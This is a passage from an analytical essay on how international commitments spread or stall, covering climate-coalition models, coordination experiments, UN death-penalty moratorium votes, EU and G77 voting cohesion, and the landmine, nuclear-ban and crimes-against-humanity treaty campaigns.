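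Much therefore depends on how quickly costs fall. Hale's main evidence is wind power. California led the world in installing turbines in the 1980s and bought them from Danish producers, who then pressed their own government to support the technology. Germany passed California in 1996, and its large market attracted Chinese manufacturers. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany spent about $3.6 billion on wind power research and subsidies, and the cost of wind power fell by 85%. China and Texas were soon installing more than traditionally green places such as California.

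The wind example supports the claim about technology well, but it is weaker evidence about promises that don't involve manufacturing, where there is no production process to improve with practice. Hale expects know-how and norms to spread in a similar way, and new industries to lobby for further action, but he concedes that norms in favour of cutting carbon were not yet widespread when he wrote.

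Hale and Barrett also disagree about whether having more actors helps. In Barrett's example, additional countries only add free riders. Hale argues that a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who will start, and less likely to have a gap between its members' thresholds for acting that stops the chain. This is one reason he welcomes the role the Paris Agreement on climate change gives to cities and companies. His argument is weaker when contributions do no good until they reach a certain total, because a small actor that starts early then gets no public benefit from its own effort. It is weaker still for actors that hardly value the shared good, such as a corrupt government that lives off its oil reserves.

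### Coalitions that shrink

A chain of commitments can also reverse after a strong start. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) models 12 regions that can join or leave a climate coalition as the planet warms. Members share technology, which in the main example raises what they gain from production by up to 1%. The coalition begins with nine regions, including China, the United States and the EU, and holds until 2026, then starts to lose members. An abrupt and irreversible change in the climate, which the simulation places in 2050, prompts all 12 regions to join, but a group of Asian countries leaves in 2054 and the Middle East in 2095.

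Rising temperatures make a universal coalition more valuable, but they increase the gain from leaving the work to others even faster. This is Barrett's result extended over time. Fear of an abrupt change shrinks coalitions or leaves them the same size, and regions join only once the change happens.

These dates are not forecasts, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the growth of clean energy. In their model, a region that cuts emissions cannot make it cheaper for the next one to do so, which rules out Hale's mechanism. The model is better evidence about coalitions whose early members do nothing to lower the cost for latecomers, and its warning seems sound for those coalitions. It also suggests technology-sharing as a partial remedy, since sharing kept all 12 regions together for longer than penalties of the same size on outsiders did.

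How much members promise also matters. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* assumes that members cooperate only in part, and its coalitions grow over time. Smaller promises leave members with less to gain by quitting.

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *Heterogeneity and global climate action*, see a danger in the varied preferences that Hale relies on. In their model, countries feel pressure to act when others act. They estimated the strength of this pressure from the climate laws that countries had passed, checked that the model fitted the three decades since 1989, and ran it forward to 2050. In this projection, climate action stopped rising and the world missed net zero.

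In this model, countries that joined reluctantly under pressure drop out once action begins to succeed and emissions fall. Their departure immediately reduces the pressure on everyone else but takes much longer to affect emissions, so more countries leave before rising emissions can bring them back. Action stays high only if peer pressure is strong and countries want similar things.

Variety may well help a group start but make its commitment harder to sustain. A varied group is more likely to include someone willing to go first, but also more likely to include members who never much wanted to join. Hale would answer that those members can come to want to take part as costs fall, in which case they would have no reason to drop out when the pressure eases.

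### Promises that wait for other promises

Conditional commitments can overcome a gap in thresholds without changing anyone's mind. In the crowd of 100 where one person will start but nobody will go second, everyone could sign a promise to act if a stated number of others do. The most cautious person would require 99 others, and everybody else would require fewer. All 100 conditions are met if all 100 people act, so the promises can take effect together. Rival companies could do the same if they had somebody they trusted to collect and count the promises.

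But conditional promises give governments a reason to bluff. A government that would act alongside 20 others can say that it needs 60. If 40 others go ahead, it benefits from their efforts without contributing. If many governments exaggerate like this, no group of them can meet one another's conditions, and nobody acts.

A minimum-participation clause, which sets how many states must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, uses the same idea. In the example with 20 polluting countries, a clause requiring all 20 seems to solve the problem. Each country knows that the treaty will fail unless it ratifies, so it compares a gain of 16.5 with no gain, and ratifies.

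The clause runs into difficulty when one country becomes a holdout, an actor whose participation matters but who stays outside. The other 19 would each gain 15.5 by rewriting the clause and going ahead without it. A country that foresees this has a good reason to hold out, because it will then get 19 for free. The clause deters free riding only if the others would rather give up the treaty than proceed without the holdout. With these numbers, that is true only of a group of four. A clause might deter more free riding if the text were very hard to reopen, because the threat to give up the treaty would be easier to believe.

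Barrett suggests that most minimum participation clauses help countries coordinate rather than keep free riders in. Governments that are willing to act alongside others can ratify early without the risk of acting alone. He points out that most treaties end up with more members than these clauses require. If the clauses were what kept free riders in, membership should stop at the minimum, because after that no single country's ratification decides whether the treaty takes effect.

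### Growing a group in the laboratory

Experiments can test some of these ideas directly, because researchers can start similar groups in different ways. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player's pay depends on that number and on the lowest number picked in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. If everyone picks 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses 30 cents. In earlier experiments, pairs of players had usually settled on 7, while groups of six or more had nearly always fallen to 1.

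Weber started five groups at their full size of 12, and in all five the lowest number fell to 1. He started another 12 groups with two players each and added the others slowly, almost always one at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers saw the lowest number from every earlier round. Five of the nine kept it at 3 or higher for at least two rounds after reaching full size, and three of those five managed 7. In the other three groups, newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, and the lowest number had fallen to 1 by the time each group had eight members.

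The evidence that slow growth works better than starting at full size is only moderately strong, because there were so few groups. In one group that failed, players noticed that the lowest number tended to drop by one whenever somebody joined. They began to expect the drop and picked lower numbers in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one player in each of four groups decide when to admit others. All four players expanded their groups too quickly at first, and cooperation dropped. Two of them started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

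Groups may also manage this without anyone in charge. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, used a similar game in which larger groups could earn more and players could leave their groups or merge them. In most cases, small groups that began with full effort grew into large ones and eventually won over the doubters.

A group can also keep the same members and raise the stakes. In a 2010 experiment at Renmin University of China, 256 people played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and could put in either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four put in the stake, each got back double. If anyone refused, those who had put in the stake lost it. The main groups all faced the same high stake, usually 14 points, in the last six rounds, but reached it in different ways.

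| Stakes in the first six rounds | Groups in which all four paid in the final round |
|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 |
| 2 points, followed by a jump to the high stake | 6 of 18 |
| Rising by 2 points a round, from 2 to 12 | 11 of 18 |

A low start helped much more when the stakes then rose slowly. Afterwards, the organisers mixed everyone into new groups at the high stake. People whose stakes had risen slowly were 12 percentage points more likely to pay at first, but they became less willing when their new partners did not pay.

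These games leave out free riding, the problem that stops Barrett's coalition at four. A player who expects all the others to pick 7, or to pay the stake, does best by doing the same. The results are good evidence that people can build trust in small steps, but much weaker evidence that small steps can stop free riding.

One actor's contribution can lead others to contribute by reducing the amount left to pay. Someone who values a new park at 10 would not pay its full cost of 15, but would pay the last 5 once others had covered the rest. Paying in instalments also puts less at risk each time, because people can stop if others don't contribute. *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* shows mathematically that patient donors, given enough rounds of payments, can complete a project this way or get ever closer to completing it.

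In *Giving Little by Little*, Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested the theory that people give more to a shared project when they can give in instalments. People did give more over several rounds than when they had a single chance, but the increase did not depend much on whether completing the project brought a bonus, or on whether players could respond to what others had given. Instalments therefore seem to increase giving, though perhaps not for the reasons the theory gives.

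Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a laboratory version of "pledge and review", in which players announce how much they will give and the group later examines what they gave. The prospect of a review led players to pledge more but had little effect on how much they contributed.

### Holding back at the start

A ratchet is a process in which each step makes the next step easier and going back harder. The difficulty of going back can make the first step smaller. Suppose a government could manage a cut of 10 this year but fears that a recession would leave it able to manage only 6 next year. It may as well promise 10 if it can revise the promise freely, but 6 is safer if this year's promise becomes next year's minimum. In the laboratory, Carlo Gallier and Bodo Sturm found that people who knew each contribution would set the minimum for the next tended to start lower.

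In Beijing, the organisers set the stakes, and the players did not know what the next round would bring. States and companies, by contrast, write their own opening promises and usually know that others will press them to improve, so they have a reason to hold something back to offer later as a concession.

Some of the growth in a commitment may therefore be an illusion. A government that could have promised 10 but starts at 6 and reaches 10 after two rounds of tightening shows more improvement than one that promised 10 at once, although it has done less. The case for a ratchet has to rest on where members end up compared with where they would have ended up without it.

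### What to look for in real cases

If these accounts are right, the history of actual commitments should show some of the following:

- Something changed for the latecomers before they joined. The cost of joining fell, staying out became more expensive, or they began to want different things.
- Where early members take credit for a fall in costs, their own spending or rules helped to cause it.
- When growth stalled, other actors were waiting for a particular holdout, and some of them moved once it did.
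- Newcomers could see whether earlier members had kept their promises, and the group gave them time to settle in before it admitted more.
- Opening promises were close to what members could manage at the time. If they were much lower, later tightening may only have recovered what members had held back.
- Members stayed when the work became expensive, including those that had joined mainly because others did.

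## How do states move from abstaining to voting yes at the United Nations?

The UN General Assembly's votes on executions are useful for studying these patterns because governments have voted on much the same text eleven times since 2007. The Assembly uses the text to call on all states to suspend executions, with a view to abolishing the death penalty. Every member state can vote on each draft twice, first in the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions, and then in the full Assembly a few weeks later.

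### The votes since 2007

| Year | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 104 | 54 | 29 |
| 2008 | 106 | 46 | 34 |
| 2010 | 109 | 41 | 35 |
| 2012 | 111 | 41 | 34 |
| 2014 | 117 | 38 | 34 |
| 2016 | 117 | 40 | 31 |
| 2018 | 121 | 35 | 32 |
| 2020 | 123 | 38 | 24 |
| 2022 | 125 | 37 | 22 |
| 2024 | 130 | 32 | 22 |
| 2026 (committee only) | 133 | 33 | 16 |

The 2026 figures come from the committee's vote on 13 November, which Infobae's *México respalda en la ONU la moratoria global* (2026) reported. The full Assembly is not due to vote until December, so the fair comparison is with the committee's 2024 vote of 131 to 36, with 21 abstentions. Support has grown by two votes since then.

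Between 2007 and 2010, no votes fell by 13, but yes votes rose by only five and abstentions by six. Between 2010 and 2024, abstentions fell by 13 and yes votes rose by 21. Opponents seem to have moved to abstention first, and abstainers to yes later.

Jordan voted no in 2007, then abstained for several rounds, and in 2024 voted yes for the third time in a row. Zambia abstained in all nine votes up to 2022 and voted yes in 2024. Antigua and Barbuda went straight from no to yes that year, while the Bahamas and Bangladesh moved from no to abstention.

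Some states moved the other way in 2024. Amnesty International's *UN member states move closer to rejecting death penalty as lawful punishment* (2024) reports that Guinea and Uganda went from yes to abstention, and Mauritania and Papua New Guinea from abstention to no. According to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, the Central African Republic and the Marshall Islands voted yes in 2022 but did not vote in 2024. Nine countries joined the yes side that year and four left it, raising the total from 125 to 130. States can evidently take back a yes vote easily, so voting yes once secures their later support only weakly at best.

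### What moves a vote

The sponsors of the UN resolution for a moratorium on the death penalty bring it back every two years, so a government that is not ready to change its vote soon gets another chance. Zambia last abstained in December 2022, the same month it abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes, and voted yes in 2024. The Zambian Observer's *Zambia Votes for Temporary Ban on the Death Penalty at the UN* (2024) reports that the justice minister presented the vote as aligning Zambia's international commitments with its own law.

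A state's vote does not always match its national law. Papua New Guinea voted no in 2020, abolished the death penalty and abstained in 2022, then voted no again in 2024.

A new government can also change a state's vote. The World Coalition Against the Death Penalty, a campaign network, links Bangladesh's first abstention to its 2024 change of power. In a draft review of research on UN voting in general, Heraty and Kilby cite evidence that foreign policy shifts most when a new leader draws support from different social groups than the last leader did. Democracies tend to vote more consistently, while poorer states that depend on aid are more likely to change position repeatedly on the same resolution.

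Some of those changes follow pressure or favours. Several studies in the same review find that the United States buys votes with aid, and since 1983 American law has required the State Department to list the votes it considers important. But the United States votes no on the moratorium, so its favours can hardly explain the growing support. European governments, also large donors, vote yes, but it is unclear whether they have used aid to win these votes.

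The choice of sponsors matters because many opponents see the resolution as an attempt to impose one region's values on everyone else. In 2007, after Italy took the initiative, the European Union presented the text with eight co-authors from outside the EU. A task force of states from several regions now runs the campaign. Brazil introduced the draft in 2018, Switzerland in 2020 and Mexico in 2026. In 2024, 70 states co-sponsored it. The complaint has continued, however, and Singapore called the draft "one-size-fits-all" in both 2018 and 2020.

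Singapore has had more success changing the text. It proposed a paragraph, on behalf of more than 30 states, affirming every country's sovereign right to develop its own legal system and decide its own penalties. The committee accepted this by 96 votes to 73 in 2018 and by 105 to 65 in 2024. Most of the resolution's sponsors dislike the paragraph, and Britain withdrew its co-sponsorship over it in 2020 (United Nations, *Third Committee Approves 12 Drafts on Organ Donation, Rights to Privacy, Development*, 2020).

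It is hard to say whether this softer wording wins votes. Pakistan voted for the paragraph in 2022 but still voted against the resolution. In 2024, though, many other states supported both. In the committee, 62 members did not vote for the resolution (36 voted against, 21 abstained and five were absent). Even if all 62 had backed Singapore's paragraph, the other 43 of its 105 supporters must have voted for the resolution too. The paragraph may help those governments defend a yes vote at home, although some would probably have voted yes without it.

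As support has grown, the sponsors have made other parts of the text more demanding, although the resolution remains a recommendation. The 2020 version acknowledged for the first time that courts apply the death penalty in ways that discriminate against women. The 2022 version added language about discriminatory laws, including those that target people for exercising their human rights. According to Business Standard's *India votes against UNGA resolution seeking moratorium on death penalty* (2026), the latest draft calls on states to stop making the death penalty mandatory for any offence, and on those that have abolished it not to bring it back.

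When governments explain their votes, the sponsors can learn what it would take to change them. Papua New Guinea's delegate complained in 2018 that the draft left out the fact that international law does not prohibit the death penalty. The sponsors could meet that objection by adding one sentence, but they would then be endorsing the legal position they want to change. Pakistan left less room for compromise in 2022. Its delegate rejected the resolution's whole framework and said that executions after a fair trial violate no other human right, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistan opposes UN resolution urging death penalty halt* (2022).

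### Did the resolution change practice or record it?

Amnesty counted at least 2,707 executions in 17 countries in 2025, 78% more than in 2024 and the most since 1981. Iran carried out about four-fifths of them. The count leaves out China, which probably executes more people than any other country but keeps the number secret. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United States all voted against the resolution in 2026, so the rise in executions is weak evidence of whether it affects the governments that support it.

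Amnesty counted 145 countries that had abolished the death penalty in law or practice by the end of 2025, 12 more than voted yes on the resolution in 2026. Its list includes a few places that are not UN members, but more states still seem to have given up executions than are willing to vote for the resolution. This is consistent with most governments changing their practice before their vote, as Zambia did. Jordan is an exception, since it votes yes but still has the death penalty.

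A state can also change its practice without changing its vote. Pakistan consistently voted against the resolution, but it introduced its own moratorium in 2008 and carried out only one execution between 2009 and 2013. It lifted the moratorium after an attack on a school in Peshawar in which 149 people died, 132 of them schoolchildren, according to The Express Tribune's *At UNGA, Pakistan opposes ban on death penalty* (2022).

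No study seems to have isolated the resolution's effect. Such a study would have to account for a strong selection effect, because the governments that vote yes are often already moving towards abolition. Amnesty International argues that the resolutions carry "considerable moral and political weight" and help to keep executions under scrutiny. That is plausible, but Amnesty has campaigned for abolition for almost five decades and has an interest in saying so.

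Treaties protect against backsliding more firmly than UN votes do. Mexico removed the death penalty from its constitution in 2005 and joined a UN protocol against it in 2007. It is also a party to the American Convention on Human Rights, under which states that have abolished the death penalty may not restore it. A later Mexican government could quickly change its UN vote, but it could not lawfully resume executions while it remained bound by that treaty.

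### How European states learned to vote together

Governments often try to agree on a common position before they vote. All EU members belong to the task force behind the moratorium, so they vote together on it easily, though on many other subjects they have taken decades to do so.

The European Community began to coordinate seriously at the UN in 1973, when West Germany became a UN member. *Fifteen Votes and One Voice?* (Strömvik, 1998) reports that by 1975 the nine delegations in New York were meeting daily, a working group was preparing their positions, and the country holding the Community's presidency was speaking for all of them. In 1977 they added an early-warning system to identify subjects they would struggle to agree on. According to a diplomatic rumour, the Soviet ambassador asked "Who are these nine?" in 1973 and was calling them "the Mighty Nine" two years later.

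The simplest measure of their success is the share of recorded votes in which all the members voted the same way.

| Year | Members | Identical votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 9 | 47% |
| 1975 | 9 | 57% |
| 1978 | 9 | 63% |
| 1983 | 10 | under 33% |
| 1990 | 12 | 46% |
| 1994 | 12 | 69% |
| 1998 | 15 | 85% |

*The Voting Practice of the Fifteen in the UN General Assembly* (Johansson-Nogués, 2004) is the source of the last figure, and it gives a lower figure for 1990, 42%. Both studies leave out the many resolutions the Assembly adopts without a vote, so the members agreed more often than the table suggests.

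The timing of these changes fits the Cold War better than it fits new procedures. The members voted together more during the détente of the 1970s, less when tension returned, and much more after the Soviet bloc collapsed. When they strengthened their foreign policy cooperation in 1981, identical voting fell in the next two sessions. Johansson-Nogués points out that the Assembly's agenda also became less divisive, as apartheid and decolonisation gave way to other subjects. Some of the growing unity may therefore have come from voting on easier questions.

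Later studies reached similar conclusions. Gatti found that the EU's diplomatic service had no significant effect on how often members voted together. In *EU cohesion at UN*, Ragger (2021) studied votes from 2004 to 2020 and found that unity on disarmament declined in the last six years of that period, as members outside NATO increasingly broke with the majority. However, coordination does seem to have some effect. *Reassessing the European Union in the United Nations General Assembly* compares the EU with six other regional organisations, including the African Union and the Arab League, and finds that only the EU becomes more united when a vote is contested.

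Joining the Community might itself change how a state votes. To test this, Strömvik scored how similarly each pair of states voted. If two states both took part in t votes, voted identically in s of them, and in another a votes one abstained while the other voted yes or no, then:

score = 100 × (s + a/2) / t

An abstention therefore counts as half a disagreement. The next table gives each country's average score with the Community's members at the time.

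| Country | 1975–80 | 1981–85 | 1986–89 | 1990–94 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece (joined 1981) | 77.0 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| Spain (joined 1986) | 77.2 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| Sweden (joined 1995) | 83.7 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 90.3 | 94.8 |
| Norway (never joined) | 87.0 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 92.9 | 94.1 |

Spain's votes moved steadily closer to the group's both before and after it joined. Sweden shifted mostly before joining, and gave up some of its tradition of voting with developing countries. These two cases suggest that joining, or preparing to join, brings a state's votes closer to the group's. But Norway ended up almost as close without ever becoming a member, so much of the movement probably had other causes.

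Greece's votes moved away from those of the other European Community members after it joined. A new party had won power in 1981, and Greek votes came much closer to the European majority after that party lost the 1990 election. Many people blamed Greece for the Community's disunity in the 1980s, although identical voting had started to fall two years before Greece joined. Strömvik thinks Greece may still have made things worse through a "knock-on effect". When one member regularly votes differently, the group cannot vote unanimously, so other members lose less by dissenting. Danish and Irish votes also moved away from those of the core members during that decade.

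### How the G77 reaches a common position

The Group of 77, or G77, is the main alliance of developing countries at the UN and now has 134 members. It works mostly on economic and budget questions. On the death penalty, its members vote on both sides.

Since 1979 a formal rule has required the G77 to decide everything by consensus. Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024), in *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue in the United Nations*, interviewed diplomats and officials about how this works. Members have to attend meetings in person to have a say, and nobody circulates minutes. One delegate from a small country said going to all the regular meetings would take half her working week. Estimates of how many members really take part in decisions in New York range from ten to just under 30.

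The EU's system is easier on small delegations. Members send their views in writing to a permanent EU delegation, which drafts a common position, and ambassadors step in if the members can't agree. EU negotiators also have some room to compromise, while G77 negotiators usually have none and must go back to the whole group whenever the other side proposes a change. However, *The multilateral politics of UN diplomacy* (Laatikainen and Smith, 2017) describes the EU's positions as particularly rigid. Any group that has worked hard to agree on a text will be reluctant to reopen it.

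G77 members that disagree have several ways to proceed:

- They can do without a common position and let each government speak for itself. They did this on peace and security when preparing for the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future.
- A powerful faction can override the others, who may go along because they expect support on something else later.
- A few members can block or water down a proposal. One small state said others had "killed" its more progressive ideas on debt.
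- Some members can bypass the group, put their own resolution to the Assembly and count on the rest to support it. African states did this successfully in 2023 with a resolution on international tax cooperation.

Rival subgroups make agreement harder. During the summit preparations, a Like-Minded Group led by Pakistan put national sovereignty first and resisted new language on human rights and gender. A Small States Group led by Singapore, with members from rich and poor countries, wanted a stronger UN. In a separate dispute over a resolution on women in development, 37 G77 members voted to restore a paragraph on overlapping forms of discrimination and 60 voted against. The 37 won with help from richer countries, and the Assembly then adopted the whole resolution by consensus.

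The G77 usually votes together. Baumann and colleagues counted every no vote or abstention by a member on an adopted resolution as a defection. On average, about 10% of members defected, and only about 3% did so on the group's own resolutions. They attribute this unity to shared economic interests, a habit of trading support, and a common opponent in the richer countries. Some of the unity also comes from pressure, since members that defect can be shut out.

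These rates are not comparable with the European figures, because a single dissenter prevents an identical vote, and a larger group is more likely to have one. If each member departed from the common line in 3% of votes, independently of the others, a group of 15 would vote identically 63% of the time (0.97 to the power of 15), and a group of 134 less than 2% of the time.

A group's official position can also exaggerate how much its members agree. In Rome, the chair of the local G77 chapter put forward a Venezuelan candidate for a post at the UN's food agency. When a richer country asked for a vote, the G77 turned out not to support the candidate.

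### What abstaining does for a group

Abstaining lets states disagree without openly opposing one another. In 1984, some European Community members voted yes while others voted no in a quarter of all votes. By 1987, this happened in only about 12%. Members voted identically in just under half of all votes that year, and in the remaining two-fifths or so, some abstained while the rest voted the same way.

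Adopting a text by consensus hides disagreement better than abstaining does, but only if no state asks for a vote. In 2025 the Third Committee voted on 41 of its 56 proposals. Denmark, speaking for the EU, complained that members had called votes on almost all the texts that used to pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* (2025).

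A state may also abstain because it needs more time. Its delegate may have no instructions, or its government may be waiting for a new law or an election. Abstaining does not commit the government to anything, however, and Zambia abstained for 15 years before it voted yes.

Abstaining and missing a vote follow different patterns. Heraty and Kilby find that countries abstain more and miss fewer votes when the United States takes a different side from China or Russia. Countries with larger economies also abstain more and miss fewer votes. Abstaining therefore looks more like a deliberate choice, while many absences probably reflect a shortage of staff. This partly conflicts with another study they review, which finds that weaker states often stay away on purpose when the major powers are divided.

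When a group of states insists on voting together, its most reluctant member can keep the others from voting yes. Suppose eight of nine members want to vote yes and the ninth will go no further than abstaining. If they must all vote the same way, all nine abstain and the resolution loses eight yes votes. The group would still count this as a success because its members voted identically, so it could keep a perfect record of unity without ever supporting a resolution.

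The eight could instead vote yes and let the ninth abstain. The group would no longer vote together, but the resolution would gain eight votes, and the ninth member could join them later without reversing a no vote.

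## How have smaller states turned joint statements into treaties?

Governments that want binding rules need a treaty, not just a UN General Assembly resolution. But the bodies that negotiate treaties on weapons and international crimes usually work by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty. Since the 1990s, smaller states have tried to get around this on four subjects. They have secured treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, and a timetable for negotiating a treaty on crimes against humanity. On autonomous weapons, they have so far secured only an agreement to keep working on a text.

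### Landmines

Antipersonnel mines keep killing and maiming people for decades after a war ends. In 1992, six aid and advocacy groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The natural place for a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. But its members decide by consensus, and when they finished revising their rules on mines in May 1996, they had only tightened the restrictions.

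By then a few governments that wanted a ban had begun meeting the campaigners separately. These governments grew into a core group that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland. In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa. Any government could take part fully if it supported a declaration in favour of a ban, and the rest could observe. Fifty states took part and 24 observed. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

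The states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines had 14 months to agree on a treaty. In December 1996 the General Assembly voted by 156 to 0, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban. Austria wrote a draft, and 111 states discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels that they would finish the treaty that year. They held the final negotiations in Oslo in September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines defending South Korea, and withdrew the requests when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999.

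This resembles Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's recommendation of starting with a small group, except that the founding group was large. The most eager states agreed on a total ban, with no reservations allowed, before the reluctant ones joined.

### Holdouts and withdrawals

By late 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members, which had together destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. Some non-members changed their behaviour anyway. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and only about a dozen still do. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have been the cause. At most, the treaty helped keep that policy in place until November 2024, when the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

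Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German news report from December 2021, describes landmines as a case where willing states agreed among themselves, put pressure on the rest and largely succeeded. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later and has since mined large parts of the country.

Like the treaty, the withdrawals began with a joint statement. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, and Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. After the required six months' notice, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using on a large scale.

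A member that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out must stay in the treaty until the war ends. Because Ukraine was at war, it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

The treaty has not collapsed, since it lost only five of its 166 members, and Norway stayed although it also borders Russia. But the departures are better evidence of how strong the treaty is than the number of members that remain. A country that nobody is likely to invade can easily give up mines, and the five that left were among the few members for which keeping the promise had become difficult. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, later than almost every other European country, and may never have wanted the ban very much.

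### From 16 states to a nuclear ban

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), five states may have nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament talks in good faith, and all other members promise never to acquire them. The members normally hold a review conference every five years and try to agree by consensus on one document covering everything. An objection to a single phrase can therefore block the whole document, as Konstantin Larionov points out in the European Leadership Network's *Expanding the UN General Assembly's role in managing disarmament and non-proliferation challenges* (2023). Even when the conferences succeeded, in 1995, 2000 and 2010, states did not keep many of the disarmament promises they made.

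In May 2012, a group of 16 states led by Switzerland issued a joint statement about what nuclear explosions do to people. It required almost nothing of the states that signed, and the number of signatories grew quickly.

| Date | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Joint humanitarian statement | 16 states |
| October 2012 | New version | 34 states |
| April 2013 | New version | 80 states |
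| October 2013 | New version | 125 states |
| October 2014 | New version | 155 states |
| April 2015 | New version | 159 states |
| December 2016 | General Assembly votes to negotiate a ban | 113 yes, 35 no, 13 abstaining |
| July 2017 | Negotiating conference adopts the treaty | 122 yes, 1 no, 1 abstaining |
| December 2026 | States that have joined | 75 states |

Some of this support was shallow. Japan, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, signed several of the later statements and then voted against negotiations in 2016. But each version of the statement gave the organisers a new list of governments to persuade. Between versions, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences where survivors, doctors and the Red Cross presented evidence.

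At the end of the Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. Because Austria made the pledge in its own name, no other government could block or weaken it, and others could join by adding their names, as 127 eventually did.

The supporters then took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority could act. The Assembly set up a working group open to every state, which in August 2016 recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Before the next vote, the United States wrote to its NATO allies urging them to vote no rather than abstain. The Netherlands abstained anyway, under pressure from its parliament. It was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the finished treaty.

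All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations, so the supporters could write a total ban. It covers developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

The members of the nuclear ban treaty finished their first review conference, which the nuclear-armed states also boycotted, in New York on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the members called on those states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems. They also agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund for victims.

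Critics say the treaty's members had nothing to give up, since nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Britain, France and the United States said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. The last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Critics also worry that public pressure works mainly in democracies, so a successful campaign might disarm Britain but not Russia.

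Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to make nuclear weapons shameful, which takes time, and that holdouts sometimes join later. Larionov cites Argentina and Brazil, which had advanced nuclear programmes and stayed out of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone for years before joining, and he credits the norm against nuclear weapons. But both countries had also replaced military governments with civilian ones and begun inspecting each other's facilities, and these changes contributed a lot to their decisions to join.

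Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons told reporters that the 2026 conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear-test veterans the week before, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. The timing suggests the conference may have played a part, but both measures deal with harm from past tests and don't reduce either country's nuclear arsenal.

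So far, the critics have the stronger argument on arsenals. The ban also gained only two members between February 2025 and December 2026. The claim that it would wreck the NPT is weaker. NPT members failed to agree at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and again in May 2026, as Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mentions. The 2015 failure came before anyone had started negotiating a ban. Larionov argues that in 2022 the ban's supporters were ready to accept a much weakened text, but Russia blocked it.

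### Crimes against humanity

Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Treaties require states to prevent and punish genocide and torture, but no equivalent treaty covers crimes against humanity. The International Criminal Court can try people for these crimes, but it had only 124 member states in 2024 and no jurisdiction over nearly 70 others, according to Newsday. In 2019 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a draft treaty and sent it to the General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions.

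All UN members sit on that committee and could have moved ahead by majority vote, but by custom they decide by consensus, which Russia and China used to block progress for three years. In autumn 2022 Mexico and seven other states introduced a resolution to begin detailed talks, and the number of co-sponsors rose to 86. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, introducing a text meant that under the committee's procedure the opponents would have to call for a vote themselves and risk exposing themselves as a tiny minority.

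Many of the sponsors did not want a vote either. Smaller states thought consensus gave them more influence over the committee's decisions. Britain and the United States feared that a vote would set a precedent others could use to push through draft treaties the two countries opposed. So the two sides bargained. Mexico had proposed two weeks of talks in 2023, and the sponsors accepted one week that year and another in 2024. They also dropped a planned special committee to satisfy China. China accepted a "working group" instead, which would have shut out campaigners, but Russia objected to the term, and the final wording left room for campaigners to attend.

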